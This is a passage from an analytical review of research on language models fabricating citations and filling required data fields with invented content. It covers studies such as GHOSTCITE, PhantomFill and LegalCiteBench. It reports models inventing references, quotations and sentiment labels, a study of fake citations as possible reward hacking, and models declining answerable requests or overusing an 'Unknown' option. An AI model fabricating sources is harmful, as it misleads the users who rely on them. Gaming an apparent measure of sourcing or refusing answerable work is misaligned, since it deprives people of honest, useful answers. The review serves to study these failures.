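Because of this caution, Opus 4.8 named a real paper in only 37.7 percent of its responses, by subtraction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fabricated 13.0 percent of the time and seldom declined, named one in at least 84 percent. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for a 75 percent confidence threshold, each real paper would earn one point and each fabrication would lose three. Opus 4.8 would then score about 7 points per hundred responses, and Sonnet 4.5 at least 45. Opus 4.8 may have declined many requests that it could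 have answered. But Sonnet 4.5's score is too high if some of its real papers were irrelevant, because Topaz and colleagues did not check whether a paper supported the passage.

### Obeying a date window

A model can often appear to meet a user's condition without knowing anything more. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models 144 questions, such as what evidence supports a certain claim, from six areas of scholarship. Each answer had to be a short academic text with a reference list. In one version of the prompt, every reference had to date from a given range of years. Another asked for a survey of the field with eight references instead of five. A third told the model not to claim access to memorized training documents, and a fourth combined all these demands. The models ran at temperature zero and produced 17,443 citations.

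The table gives the share of citations that Zhao and colleagues could match to an existing work.

| Model | No constraint | Date window | Survey | All constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.381 | 0.119 | 0.475 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4o | 0.235 | 0.019 | 0.203 | 0.005 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.090 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

With a date window, Claude Sonnet's rate fell by more than two thirds and GPT-4o's by more than nine tenths. Yet only 0.1 to 2.6 percent of the models' citations fell outside the window. The models also didn't shorten their lists when they ran out of real works. Claude Sonnet averaged five references per answer both with and without the window. A model can easily give a year that fits the request, because any year in the range will do, and it can then build the rest of the reference around that year.

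All the date windows ended in 2025 and half of them covered five years or less, so they directed the models towards recent literature, which their training data covers least well. Zhao and colleagues did not test a window on older work, so their result doesn't separate the effect of recency from the effect of having to meet any condition.

The fabricated references combined familiar parts in several ways. Some paired a well-known journal or conference with a title that never appeared there. Others grouped surnames from the right field, though those researchers had not written any such paper together. Some titles closely paraphrased real ones, and some DOIs had a valid pattern but led nowhere. Models that had to avoid claiming access to training documents often omitted the DOI or wrote "n/a", but still supplied the rest of the reference.

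### Does training data explain the errors?

If models fabricate because they saw too little about a work in training, they should make more errors on obscure and recent works. In the largest test of this, *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30. They extracted 331,809 references and found no matching title for 50.3 percent of them. The share without a match ranged from 14.2 percent for a DeepSeek model to 94.9 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan.

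A model could format its answers well and still recall references poorly. The prompt required JSON, a strict data format, and Grok 4 produced it correctly 99 percent of the time but fabricated 80 percent of its references. Hunyuan and ByteDance's Seed did poorly at both, formatting their output correctly only 63 and 49 percent of the time. Models do sometimes give garbled answers, then, but lawyers and journal editors are unlikely to see many of them.

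The share of fabrications rose steadily with publication year, from 27.6 percent of references dated 2000 to 98.8 percent of those dated 2025. This rise fits the training-data explanation but doesn't establish it. The models came out between late 2024 and September 2025, so their training data could have included few papers from 2025. But the models also generated the years, and an invented paper has no true date. If models tend to put recent years on invented papers, the same pattern would appear even if they recalled old and new papers equally well.

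Naser's comparison avoids part of this problem by varying the request. It asked ten models about topics in four academic areas, requesting either the most important and influential papers or significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The fabrication rate was 55.0 percent for the influential papers and 74.1 percent for the recent ones, and every model did worse on recent work. The two prompts differ in both the fame and the date of the papers, so either could explain the difference.

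Differences between fields also suggest that models give more reliable references when more of a field's literature is in their training data. In Naser's test, 26.6 percent of references on language processing and AI failed, compared with 50.1 percent of those on structural engineering. AI researchers put much of their work on the open web, while engineers publish more of theirs in subscription journals. Xu and colleagues found rates from 28.8 percent in computational linguistics to 80.2 percent in digital libraries. The real papers that models named were also unusually well cited. Their median citation counts in Naser's test ranged from about 360 to over 1,100, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the fields as a whole.

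Frequently cited papers usually appear often in training data, so citation counts allow a finer test. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper but contained mistakes, and 17 matched no paper. For the real papers, the similarity between the generated reference and the true one correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count.

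Niimi estimates that GPT-4.1 began to move from composing references to recalling them when a paper had around 90 citations, and recalled them almost word for word from about 1,250. Both thresholds are rough. Few observations lie near the lower one, because half of the papers had more than 818 citations, and the upper one is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect references.

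GPT-4.1's titles and first authors improved for papers with fairly few citations, but coauthors and journal names mostly stayed wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Niimi's explanation is that people mention a paper's title and first author in many kinds of text but seldom list its coauthors, journal and page numbers outside a bibliography. The same explanation accounts for the invented coauthors that Topaz and colleagues found.

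The accuracy of the year, however, was unrelated to the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. The prompt may also have caused errors in the year, because it specified recent papers and included a template with the year 2023. All four faulty references that Niimi prints as examples give 2023 instead of the true year.

Models sometimes got references wrong even when the paper was widely cited. One reference took its author names from a paper on generative adversarial networks, a technique for generating images, and gave a title that none of those authors had used, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The real paper had 19,612 citations, but its lead author had published two works with nearly identical titles, and several surveys used similar wording. Niimi traced the parts of an invented marketing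 paper and found that the first two surnames, the opening of the title and the journal came from different real publications. The rest of the title and the numbers were made up.

Repeating a request also helps to distinguish recall from invention. Xu and colleagues repeated the same requests and measured stability as one minus the number of different titles divided by the number of references. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for fabricated ones, which means that every hundred fabricated references contained about 96 different titles. In Naser's test, 28.6 percent of the titles that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real paper, compared with 88.9 percent of those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models was an even better sign, as 95.6 percent of the titles that three or more models gave matched a real paper. These results are consistent with a model storing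 famous references and sampling the others from many plausible combinations.

Training data therefore explains a good deal about which references go wrong. The results fit less well with the simplest version of the statistical theory, in which errors come from facts that appear once or never. A paper with 90 citations has presumably appeared in many bibliographies, yet GPT-4.1 was still unreliable for papers cited that often. Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models have limited capacity fits better. It is also consistent with the results of Topaz and colleagues, in which the smallest model tested from each developer found the fewest verifiable papers. However, developers also change the training data and methods between models, and newer models aren't always better. Naser found more failures for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5.

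### Recovering the citations in a judicial opinion

Court citations are even harder. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) turns each of 1,000 American judicial opinions from the past decade into questions a lawyer might ask. For example, a New Jersey lawyer asks which precedents to cite for a client who was a passenger in a car that police searched without a warrant. The correct answer is the list of authorities cited in the original opinion, including volume and page numbers.

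The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list) and recall (the share of the court's list that the model found), on a scale from 0 to 100. The best of 21 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80. Giving the models some of the citations and asking for the rest did not help; the top score was 6.35. SaulLM-54B, a model with extra training on legal text, scored 3.77 and 4.06 on the two tasks.

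These scores understate how much case law the models know. A competent lawyer could answer the New Jersey question with good precedents that the court didn't cite, and would get no credit for them. The models also had a 400-token limit, which restricted how much of a long list they could reproduce.

Chen and colleagues' "misleading answer rate" has the same problem. It is the share of low-scoring responses that name a specific case or citation instead of abstaining. The rate was above 94 percent for 20 of the 21 models and 89 percent for GPT-5-mini. Models with a poor answer therefore nearly always gave it anyway, but this is not a fabrication rate, because it also counts real cases that the court did not cite.

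Models did better at judging a case that the prompt named. When Chen and colleagues asked whether a named case was the right authority and, if not, which case was, scores ranged from 67 to 96. On a related task, identifying the source of an anonymized set of facts, most models scored close to 40. The grading scale gives two points out of five for naming the wrong case and none for a missing answer, so a model that was always wrong would score 40 and one that always abstained would score zero. The scale rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues found other benchmarks do.

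Chen and colleagues also instructed three small open models not to guess and to state when they could not verify a citation. The misleading answer rate fell from 100 to 62.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.8 to 69.9 percent for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100 to 98.3 percent for Mistral-7B. Citation scores stayed near zero for all three. Two of the models could therefore abstain much more often than they did by default, but the instruction could not supply the knowledge they lacked.

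### How database gaps and forced requests affect the rates

Fabrication rates from different tests are not directly comparable, because researchers use different rules for what counts as a match. Consider a reference with the right title, journal and year but entirely wrong authors. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so they would call it valid. Topaz and colleagues would call it verifiable, provided that its identifier worked, but not correct in every field. Zhao and colleagues computed a score from the similarity of the title (t), authors (a), year (y) and venue (v):

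s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

The reference would score 0.80. They required 0.85 for an existing work and called anything below 0.60 fabricated, so this one would be "unresolved".

Between 36 and 61 percent of the citations in their test were unresolved. When they checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 real and 15 still unclear. If the other unresolved citations divide in the same way, Claude Sonnet's fabrication rate rises from 16 to 37 percent without a date window and from 35 to 59 percent with one.

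Strict matching can also count real papers as fabricated. Naser's headline rates run from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but they count near matches as hallucinations. An automated web search confirmed 71 of 75 such near matches as real papers. Accepting near matches lowers the range to between 9.3 and 23.8 percent and moves GPT-5-nano from second place to fifth. The headline rates also appear to include prompts that supplied a list of candidate papers, since the rates for influential and recent papers are both higher than the overall rate of 41.7 percent. Including those prompts lowers the headline rates.

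Gaps in databases and typing errors can make real references look fake. These false alarms are a small share of what gets flagged when many references are fake, but they outnumber the fakes when nearly all are genuine. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the model-generated references they had classed as invalid and confirmed 392. They then ran the same software on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from computer science conferences. It flagged 2,530, but a month of manual searching showed that 1,301 of these were real and another 490 were websites or other non-academic sources.

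The remaining 739 invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07 percent of the total. The share of papers affected averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. Some of these papers predate ChatGPT, so language models can't have produced all the bad references, but the increase coincides with wider use of the models. The same team surveyed 94 researchers, and 41.5 percent admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

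Models could not replace a database for checking references. Xu and colleagues gave the 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid entries and asked which were real. The models averaged 38 percent accuracy, worse than guessing, even with web search on. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also tested models with web search, in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, and found that the models got every field right in only 50.9 percent of entries.

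The wording of the request also matters. Xu and colleagues demanded an exact number of references and ruled out explanations, apologies and empty lists. They also asked for "realistic and credible references", which could lead a model to write plausible ones rather than real ones. Zhao and colleagues asked for exactly five or eight references. In such tests, a model that can correctly cite only three suitable papers must either give too few references or invent the rest, so the fabrication rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

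Naser gave models conflicting instructions, telling them to cite only papers they were confident existed but to list at least eight. The two GPT-5 models gave about 3,300 and 3,600 references, while the others each gave between 6,800 and 9,000. The GPT-5 models also had the lowest failure rates under strict matching. They may have left out low-confidence references, although they could also recall more papers correctly.

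Pressure can't be the whole explanation. Topaz and colleagues asked for one complete reference at a time, and two Claude models declined a substantial share of those requests. The other 24 models rarely declined the same requests.

### Do models volunteer citations?

All these tests ask for references, so they don't show whether models would supply references without being asked. To find out, Naser added a control condition in which the ten models explained the same topics without a request for citations. None of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, and Naser concluded that requests cause citation hallucination and that models have no intrinsic tendency towards it.

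The prompts do not support that conclusion. The control prompt included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references" and repeated the ban in the question itself. The result shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite. None of these tests examines whether models add citations when the prompt doesn't mention them.

Naser's method of counting citations would also have missed informal ones. In the control responses, the software counted a citation only if it had at least two signs of a formal reference, such as an author with a year and the name of a journal. A remark like "Smith showed this in 2019" would not have counted, even if it was fabricated.

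A fair control would ask for an explanation without mentioning citations and count every named source, including informal ones. It would also need to cover kinds of writing in which readers expect citations, such as legal briefs and literature reviews. A model that adds citations there without being asked may be filling in a familiar format. Unrequested citations in a casual explanation would be better evidence of a preference for authoritative forms.

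## Experiments that change only the format or add a citation

A fabrication in the recall tests could come from missing knowledge, the format of the request, or both. An experiment can separate these causes by keeping the question the same and changing only the answer's format. Usman (2026) did this in *PhantomFill*, using questions that nobody could answer from the supplied material.

### One question in three formats

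One item is a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of the replies. Usman asked thirteen models how people were reacting. Any claim about what people said or felt is a fabrication, because the model has seen nothing they wrote. Each model answered in three formats:

- **Prose**, in two to four sentences.
- **A form with escape values**, which are entries for "insufficient evidence" or "none". The form is in JSON and covers the overall sentiment, the main themes, a representative reaction and the level of controversy. Every field accepts an escape value.
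- **A form with required fields.** The model must pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a quotation. No field has an escape value.

In prose, GPT-5.5 fabricated in one of 40 trials and said in the other 39 that there was no reply data. It also used the escape values whenever they were available. With required fields and no escape values, it fabricated in all 40 trials, reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had not been given.

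The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model fabricated. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Claude Opus, which had 53 trials on each form. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
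| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B (open-weight) | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B (open-weight) | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

The experiment's design partly determines the results in the last column. When the form requires a sentiment label and offers no option such as "unknown", a model can only name a sentiment or break the form, so its fabrication rate mostly measures how often it completes the form. Haiku broke the form in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53, explaining in prose why they could not fill in the fields honestly. Software that expects JSON would treat these replies as errors.

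GPT-5.5 is also the only model that changed so sharply. The open-weight models and Sonnet already fabricated in most of their prose answers, so there was little room for their rates to rise on the form. Haiku fabricated in over half of its prose answers but never on the required form. The format therefore explains GPT-5.5's fabrications well, but not those of most other models.

### Why models fill in the form

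The nine open-weight models fabricated in 60 to 100 percent of trials even when every field had an escape value such as "insufficient evidence", so they weren't fabricating only because the form left them no alternative. GPT-5.5 does fit that explanation. Usman then tested five of the nine with grammar-constrained decoding, in which the program lets the model choose only tokens that the form permits. The escape values were always permitted, yet all five models fabricated in every trial. They never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the reaction, but they used one 12 times for the level of controversy. A typical output gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction nobody wrote, and then gave "insufficient evidence" for controversy.

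Usman concludes that these models can produce the escape value but don't use it when that would mean not answering. However, the same five models fabricated in 82 to 100 percent of their prose answers, when nothing stopped them from abstaining. A simpler possibility is that they treat thousands of likes as evidence of approval, which would let them fill in the sentiment but give them less evidence about controversy.

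Usman also tried a written instruction not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, where models answered in prose, this instruction cut fabrication from 39 to 4 percent. With required fields, it failed for four of six models (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemmas). Opus resisted fabrication with or without the instruction, and Phi-4 went from 100 percent to zero by entering null, the JSON code for an empty value, in every field. With only ten trials per model, these results are rough, but they suggest that a developer who relies on such an instruction could lose its protection by switching to a form. Without a form, instructions to abstain can work very well. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), one eliminated hallucination in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a 50-question test, although both models then declined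 10 percent of the questions they could have answered.

A second set of items gives the clearest evidence that GPT-5.5 was complying with the format. Usman wrote 20 customer support tickets with details such as priority and number of previous contacts, but replaced the customer's words with "call audio not transcribed". GPT-5.5 again fabricated only when the fields were required. It chose a sentiment label in all 20 trials, for example "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three previous contacts, and invented complaints in 3 of 20. In the quotation field, which accepted any text, it wrote "no quote available" and never invented a quotation. According to the paper's abstract, the model quotes customers it never heard, but the paper's own counts contradict this.

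GPT-5.5 therefore expressed doubt in fields that had room for it and supplied a label in the others. When Usman included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

Usman's explanation is that developers train models to treat following a form as a requirement and abstaining as only a preference, so models follow the form when the two conflict. The Claude results suggest that training matters more than size, since Haiku, the smallest of the three, refused the required form most consistently. But Usman did not vary the training, and the differences depend on the subject. For example, Sonnet fabricated a crowd's reactions in 90 percent of trials and a customer's in none.

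Developers sometimes explicitly ask for filler values. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs models that cannot find a required value to use the form's default if it has one, the first entry if the field has a fixed list, or a placeholder such as "#" if the field takes text. They may enter null only where the form permits it. A model that follows these rules will sometimes report the first item on a list as though it had found it in the image.

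JSON itself does not seem to be the problem. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models' decisions to approve or deny requests, and found almost no difference between JSON and free text across 5,760 trials. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports a few cases in which structured output helped, including gains of 4 to 13 points for two models on logic puzzles. But those tasks had answers, so the models could complete the form without being dishonest.

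### From data fields to citations

A case citation is like a required field in that its standard format has no place to express doubt. Once a model has begun a citation, it can only finish it in that format or abandon it, much as GPT-5.5 could only choose a sentiment or break the required format.

The comparison does not explain why a model begins a citation. The writer of a brief can state a principle without citing a case, or admit to finding none, whereas a program may reject a form with an empty field. A model can also reasonably guess that a customer who has called three times before is "frustrated", but it has little basis for guessing a docket number, which is mostly arbitrary. GPT-5.5 did not invent a customer quotation, the part of Usman's form most like a fabricated authority. Usman tested only synthetic posts and tickets in English, so the results may not carry over to legal or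 scholarly writing.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes fields closer to docket numbers, in an assistant built to search a factory's records with Qwen3-32B. In 72 searches where the fields accepted any text, the model invented 43 percent of the identifiers. It once searched for a nonexistent station called "BOND-1". The database returned no records, but the model reported that the bonding station's quality was excellent. The model had access to the correct vocabulary, so missing information does not explain the error. There was no prose version for comparison, so we can't tell how much the format contributed.

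Models can also produce the right format with wrong values when the source text contains the answers. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models documents and transcripts and asked them to extract facts as JSON. GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON with the required structure 99.3 percent of the time, but only 79.8 percent of the values were correct, and only 46.9 percent of the outputs had no errors. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the expected answer is "American". Even so, valid JSON is weak evidence that the values in it are correct.

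### Asking for sources and permitting doubt

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports a similar experiment with citations. The 900 questions covered American federal case law, medicine and other research, and were split equally among well-known works, obscure works and works that did not exist. Naboulsi put each question to twelve open-weight models in four ways: on its own, with a request for at least two citations, with a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and with a request for a longer answer that did not mention sources.

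The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Questions | Question alone | Citations requested | Doubt permitted | Longer answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16.2 | 44.9 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Obscure works | 29.4 | 50.9 | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Nonexistent works | 55.0 | 60.8 | 13.9 | 68.1 |
| All case law | 17.9 | 53.7 | 7.7 | 22.2 |

These figures combine three models that had only pretraining with nine that also had post-training. In the post-trained models, requesting citations raised the estimated fabrication rate from 34.2 to 73.7 percent, while requesting a longer answer raised it to only about 45 percent. The three pretrained-only models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so their fabrication rate fell. Naboulsi later added a fourth pretrained-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, which fabricated more when asked for citations, as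 the post-trained models did.

The increase for well-known works is surprising because models are most likely to cite these works correctly. The demand for two citations may explain it, since a model that cites the right work still has to supply another. The scoring adds to the effect, because one fake citation marks the whole answer as fabricated and the request raised the average number of citations from 0.87 to 1.48. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the contrast between pretrained and post-trained models shrank considerably but did not disappear.

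Asking for a longer answer about nonexistent works produced even more fabrication than asking for citations.

Adding one sentence to the prompt that permitted the models to express doubt reduced fabrication for every type of question, but it also made the models cite less. The share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7 to 31.9 percent. The share with a detected fabrication fell by about two thirds. By subtraction, the share with citations but no detected fabrication fell by nearly two fifths, from about 34 to 21 percent.

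The size of these effects is uncertain because Naboulsi used an AI judge with web search that was right about 78 percent of the time when it called a citation fabricated. With Naboulsi's preregistered checking procedure, the estimated increase in post-trained models is 31.7 to 57.2 percent, which is smaller but still large.

Naboulsi tested for reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure, such as how well sourced an answer looks, at the expense of what the measure is meant to capture. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit models simply following a request for citations, and Naboulsi acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the two. The experiment also does not show whether models cite sources without being asked, because even the questions without further instructions asked about particular works.

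Pressure can come from the tone of a request as well as its content. *Tone Matters* (2026) varied prompts about images from neutral to coercive and found that hallucination increased in some cases and decreased in others as the prompts became more forceful.

### "None of the above"

Multiple-choice questions also restrict how a model can express doubt. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested models on unanswerable questions about images. On one group of images, GPT-4o abstained 57.1 percent of the time when given a list of options and 89.2 percent of the time without one.

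Adding a "none of the above" option does not always help. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the right answer from questions about videos. Six models gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero and chose a wrong answer about as confidently as they had chosen before the right answer was removed.

Models are less likely to reject wrong answers when those answers are plausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models selected "none of the above" for 93 to 100 percent of lists of random wrong options, but for only 7 to 37 percent of lists of wrong options from European Court of Human Rights cases. This may apply to citations, because a wrong page number looks as plausible as the right one.

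Models can also overuse an option that lets them avoid answering. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic questions whose answers were all either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option reduced accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5 percent of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

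Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They would get that score if they could answer about a third of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, so many of the abstentions may have been justified. The extra option had little effect on questions that already had four possible answers.

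These results suggest that models do use ways to express doubt, but not reliably. They sometimes choose an escape value when they don't need it and fail to choose it when they do. A developer who adds one therefore has to test it on questions both with and without answers.

### Adding a citation to the prompt

Other researchers have added citations to prompts to test whether this changes how a model judges a claim. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) introduces FalseCite, a dataset of false claims with and without invented attributions. One claim is that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998, and one attribution is "Experts at PopCulture.com claim". The attributions were either random or matched to the topic.

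| Model | Hallucination with no citation (%) | With a random citation (%) | With a matched citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | 63.6 | 61.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6 | 53.3 | 45.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 62.5 | 77.9 | 70.8 |

The judge was another model, GPT-4.1, which was only 75.2 percent accurate on a separate test of spotting hallucinations. FalseCite also has no true claims, so it cannot show whether citations make models more likely to accept claims in general or just less accurate.

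Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) added true claims in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, crosses true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They tested seven models, four of them on a sample of 15,000 prompts.

Fabricated citations made all seven models less accurate on true claims. The error rate rose by 22.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.6 for GPT 5.4 mini, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10.2 for Gemma 4 31B. For the other three models, it rose by 3.2 to 3.8 points. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points.

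Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority, but a model that deferred to citations should accept true claims more readily when they come with one. Fabricated citations made Llama, Claude and GPT more accurate on false claims, reducing errors by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. These three models apparently became more likely to reject any claim with a citation, which looks more like suspicion than deference. Both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made slightly more errors on false claims (up to 4.6 points), as expected if they deferred to citations.

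The result for GPT 5.4 mini conflicts with the large increase that Mao and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

Khurana and colleagues also state that true claims with fabricated citations produced the most errors in every model, but this is false for two models in their own figures. Gemma 3 4B got 24.1 percent of these prompts wrong, compared with 42.2 percent of false claims that had no citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the error rates were 16.3 percent and 19.4 percent, respectively.

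The effects were largest in general knowledge, where Llama and Claude each misjudged about 77 percent of true claims that had fabricated citations. Comparisons between real and fabricated citations mean little in this domain, however, because the claims came from Wikipedia and had no scholarly references. The researchers made the "real" citations by borrowing authors, journals and years from the other three domains. A true statement about a pop group might therefore cite a medical article, a mismatch that would be a good reason to question it.

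Citations had the least effect in law, where the increases in errors were often too small to distinguish from chance. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the specialized style of legal citations makes models more careful. However, their fabricated legal citations consisted of an author, a year and a publication from a ranking of law journals, and the researchers did not test invented court cases like "Varghese".

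Khurana and colleagues sorted publications into four tiers of prestige, and error rates varied between tiers by only 0.5 to 3.7 points, with no consistent order. An invented article in a leading journal had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. This result doesn't support the idea that models favor the most authoritative source available, but it covers only how they respond to citations in a prompt. A journal's prestige could have little effect on how a model evaluates a claim and still make the model more likely to name that journal in an invented reference.

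## Measurements of confidence inside the model

A citation's wording does not show how much probability the model gave to its details, so researchers study token probabilities, compare repeated answers, and examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They often find low confidence in the details of an invented reference, but some false answers show no sign of low confidence.

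### How an average hides low confidence

Suppose a citation has 40 tokens, of which 32 belong to the frame and 8 fill slots such as the page number. For illustration, let the model give each frame token a probability of 0.98 and each slot token a probability of 0.2. A common score for the whole text is the geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together and takes the 40th root:

(0.98³² × 0.2⁸)^(1/40) ≈ 0.71

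With a score of 0.71, the model looks fairly confident, although it gave each detail a probability of only 0.2. The table compares this citation with one the model recalls well, whose slot tokens each have a probability of 0.9. In the last row, each citation is part of a longer answer whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.98.

| | Slot tokens at 0.2 | Slot tokens at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of all eight slot tokens together | 0.0000026 | 0.43 |
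| Average for the 40-token citation | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Average for a 400-token answer containing it | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The eight slot tokens differ greatly between the two citations, but the average for the longer answer barely changes. An ordinary true sentence can also average 0.71 because it can be worded in many ways.

Researchers use an average because the product of the token probabilities shrinks with every added token, which makes long answers look less certain than short ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes this length correction as a widely used rule of thumb. Perplexity, another common score, is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so it hides the same information as the average.

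One remedy is to give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. In an example from *MARS* (2024), "Mars is known as the Red Planet", only the first word answers the question, so its probability should count for more than the others. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) weights each token by its relevance, estimated by how much the meaning changes when the token is deleted. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) takes its weights from a separate model trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which gives little weight to tokens that serve only the sentence's structure.

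The deletion method may work poorly on citations. Removing one digit from a docket number changes which case it identifies, but a program that compares meanings may rate the two versions as nearly the same.

The probability in a slot can also be low because many answers would be correct. If a user asks for an article on a subject and fifty articles would do, even a model that can cite them all accurately may spread its probability over their first authors. Once the model has written a particular title, however, only one list of authors is correct, so low probabilities for the authors' names are better evidence of invention.

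### Comparing the meaning of repeated answers

A language model divides probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris", so its token probabilities can make it look uncertain about the answer when it is only uncertain about the phrasing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore measure uncertainty over meanings. They use this measure to detect confabulations, which they define as arbitrary and incorrect outputs.

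The usual procedure, as *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, is to ask the model the same question several times with random sampling. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

With ten answers and natural logarithms, H is 0 if they all agree, 0.61 if they split seven to three, and 2.30 if all ten differ. A model that invents a new page number each time would score high, even if every answer is a perfectly formatted citation.

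Generating ten answers to check one takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces that computation with a Bayesian estimate, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from the model's activations.

Longer answers cause another problem because they contain many claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to a single claim by generating 25 other answers and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. This could fail for an invented case, because if none of the other answers mentions it, they may all go into the "neither" group, and the entropy would be zero, as if the model were certain.

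### Asking who wrote a reference

Repeated questioning works well for references because a work has one set of authors, so a model's answers should match. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 titles of computer science works from each of six models. A web search found no match for 46.8 percent of GPT-4's titles and 59.6 percent of ChatGPT's. The researchers then asked each model who had written each work, in three separate sessions per title, and used the same model to measure how much the names overlapped. They also asked directly whether the work existed, ten times in each of three wordings.

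One invented title was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model answered that the paper existed, but listed Mark Braverman and three others as its authors in one session and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another.

Agrawal and colleagues measured success with the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen invented title is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Comparing GPT-4's author lists gave an AUC of 0.878. The method did poorly on GPT-3 and the smaller Llama 2 models.

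The check fails when a model attributes an invented work to the same authors every time. GPT-4 made up a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and attributed it three times to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also wrongly flag a real work whose authors the model cannot recall.

These models are old, but the result agrees with the later finding that GPT-5's fabricated titles rarely repeat. In both cases, the low confidence shows only when someone asks the same question more than once. Asking ChatGPT in several new conversations who had decided "Varghese" might have revealed that the case was fake.

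### Which parts of a reference go wrong

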